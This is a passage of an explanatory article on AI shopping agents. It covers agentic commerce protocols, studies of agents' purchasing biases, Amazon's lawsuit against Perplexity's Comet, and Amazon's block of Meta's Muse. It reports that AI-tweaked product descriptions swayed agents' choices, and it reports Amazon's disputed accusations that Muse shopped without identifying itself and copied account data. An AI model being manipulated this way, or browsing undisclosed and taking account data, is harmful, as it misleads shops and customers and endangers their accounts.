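An agent can carry out these steps in two ways. The first is to use the shop's ordinary website, much as a person would. Comet, a web browser made by the company Perplexity, has a built-in AI assistant that works this way. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the assistant takes screenshots of an Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. This method needs no help from the shop, but a redesigned page can confuse the agent, and the shop may not know it is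 dealing with software.

The alternative is a direct connection, in which the shop sends product data to the agent's software and receives orders in an agreed format. This is more reliable, but the shop has to build its side of the connection. Apple's advertisement for an integration manager suggests it is taking this approach, since the job requires reading the technical documentation for several AI platforms and turning it into requirements for engineers.

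### The standards for direct connections

Technology companies have published common standards so that shops don't have to build a different connection for every agent. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It defines the messages an agent sends to create, change and complete an order. The shop can refuse the order, and it remains responsible for delivery and returns. To pay, the agent can give the shop a token instead of a card number. The token works only for that shop and up to a set amount.

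Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in the same month to address a different problem, how to prove that the user approved a purchase. The protocol turns the user's approval into a digitally signed record called a mandate. One kind records what the user asked for, and another records the exact basket and price they accepted. If the user later disputes the charge for the watch, the shop and the bank can check whether the agent bought what the user approved.

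In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify and several large retailers. It covers more of the shopping process, from finding a product to getting help after the purchase.

Apple names none of these standards in its five listings. According to 凤凰网, it had not said by 3 December which outside agents could connect to its shop. It does ask that the integration manager be familiar with "major platforms", so it may expect to support more than one standard, or to wait and see which lasts.

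### How agents choose between products

Connecting to an agent gets Apple's products considered, but the agent may still recommend something else. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested what influences that choice in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built an imitation online shop and asked agents running on several leading models to buy ordinary products from it. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure each one's effect separately.

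All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns, so no single position was best for every agent. The agents were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. They also favoured lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied greatly between models. The researchers also had another AI make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to the agents, and in some cases this substantially raised a product's share of sales.

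Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a stronger bias in a simulated market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received instead of waiting to compare it with others, so a quick response gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

These specific biases may not last, because both experiments used 2025 models that AI companies have since replaced. Neither experiment tested how agents choose Apple products in real shops. Someone who asks for an iPhone has already made the main choice, so the order of products on a page hardly matters. It matters more if they ask for "a good tablet for drawing". Still, the experiments give Apple a good reason to check each agent separately, and again after every new model.

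This is largely the intelligence lead's job. Apple wants that person to analyse "engagement, conversion, and journey completion", which roughly means whether people take an interest, whether they buy, and whether they get to the end of the process. An invented example shows why it would want all three. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two agents for a tablet:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
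| Answers that include an iPad | 600 | 300 |
| People who start to order one | 60 | 30 |
| People who complete the order | 15 | 24 |

Agent A recommends the iPad twice as often as Agent B but produces fewer sales, because three quarters of its customers give up during the order. Apple should look for a fault in the checkout those customers use. With Agent B, four in five customers complete the order, so Apple would gain more from finding out why the iPad is missing from 700 answers. The agent may have the wrong price, or there may be good reasons to recommend another tablet.

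Apple would see completed orders in its own records, but it would need the agents' owners to share the number of answers or have to ask the agents many test questions itself.

### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

While Apple is preparing for outside agents, Amazon has tried to stop some of them from using its shop. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, arguing that the company's Comet browser had entered its site without permission. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

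*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that Amazon initially won a federal district court order in March 2026 requiring Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Fashion Law reports that the court found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's authorisation. The court thought Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the customers' permission was not enough.

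On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The central question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when a customer tells Comet to buy something. The judges decided that the customer does, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On this view, Comet is the customer's tool, and Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity itself had broken either law.

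Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's August opinion, in which he wrote that banning Comet "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

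Perplexity's victory is narrow. The appeals court decided only whether to keep a temporary order, and it sent the case back to the district court. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) notes that the judges stressed the limits of their decision. They also did not order Amazon to give agents access, so Amazon could still try to block them by technical means or under its terms of use.

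Ten days after the court's refusal, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched earlier in September. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon began seeing a message that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted as customers. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the agent entirely.

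Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use its shop, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). Amazon also said that Muse seemed to capture customers' login details, and 凤凰网 adds that Amazon accused the agent of copying account data. Meta replied that Muse cannot see secure login details or card information. Both companies could be right about the logins if Meta's software stores them somewhere the language model cannot read.

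Shops can reasonably want agents to identify themselves. If an agent orders the wrong item 500 times, the shop has to handle the returns, and it can't find the cause if the agent looks like 500 ordinary customers. Stored passwords are also a risk, because one break-in at the agent's owner could expose accounts at many shops.

The case for agents is that customers should be able to choose their own tools. A person may compare prices on Amazon and buy the cheapest suitable blender, and it is hard to see why they should lose that right by having software do it. Amazon's commercial interest in the outcome also makes its objections less convincing. It runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and sells ads in its search results that an agent can ignore. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship. According to the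 headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Apple has less to lose from shopping agents than Amazon does, because it makes most of its money from selling its products, no matter who helps the customer find them. An agent that can't shop on Amazon might send some iPad buyers directly to Apple. But Apple has more reason to worry about agents having customers' passwords, since the account people use to buy a watch may also give access to their photos and backups.

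A direct connection could let an agent place an order without the customer's Apple password. It would also let Apple decide which agents to admit and what information they receive, which fits the listings' emphasis on privacy and trust. Apple has not said what it would do about agents that use its website without asking.
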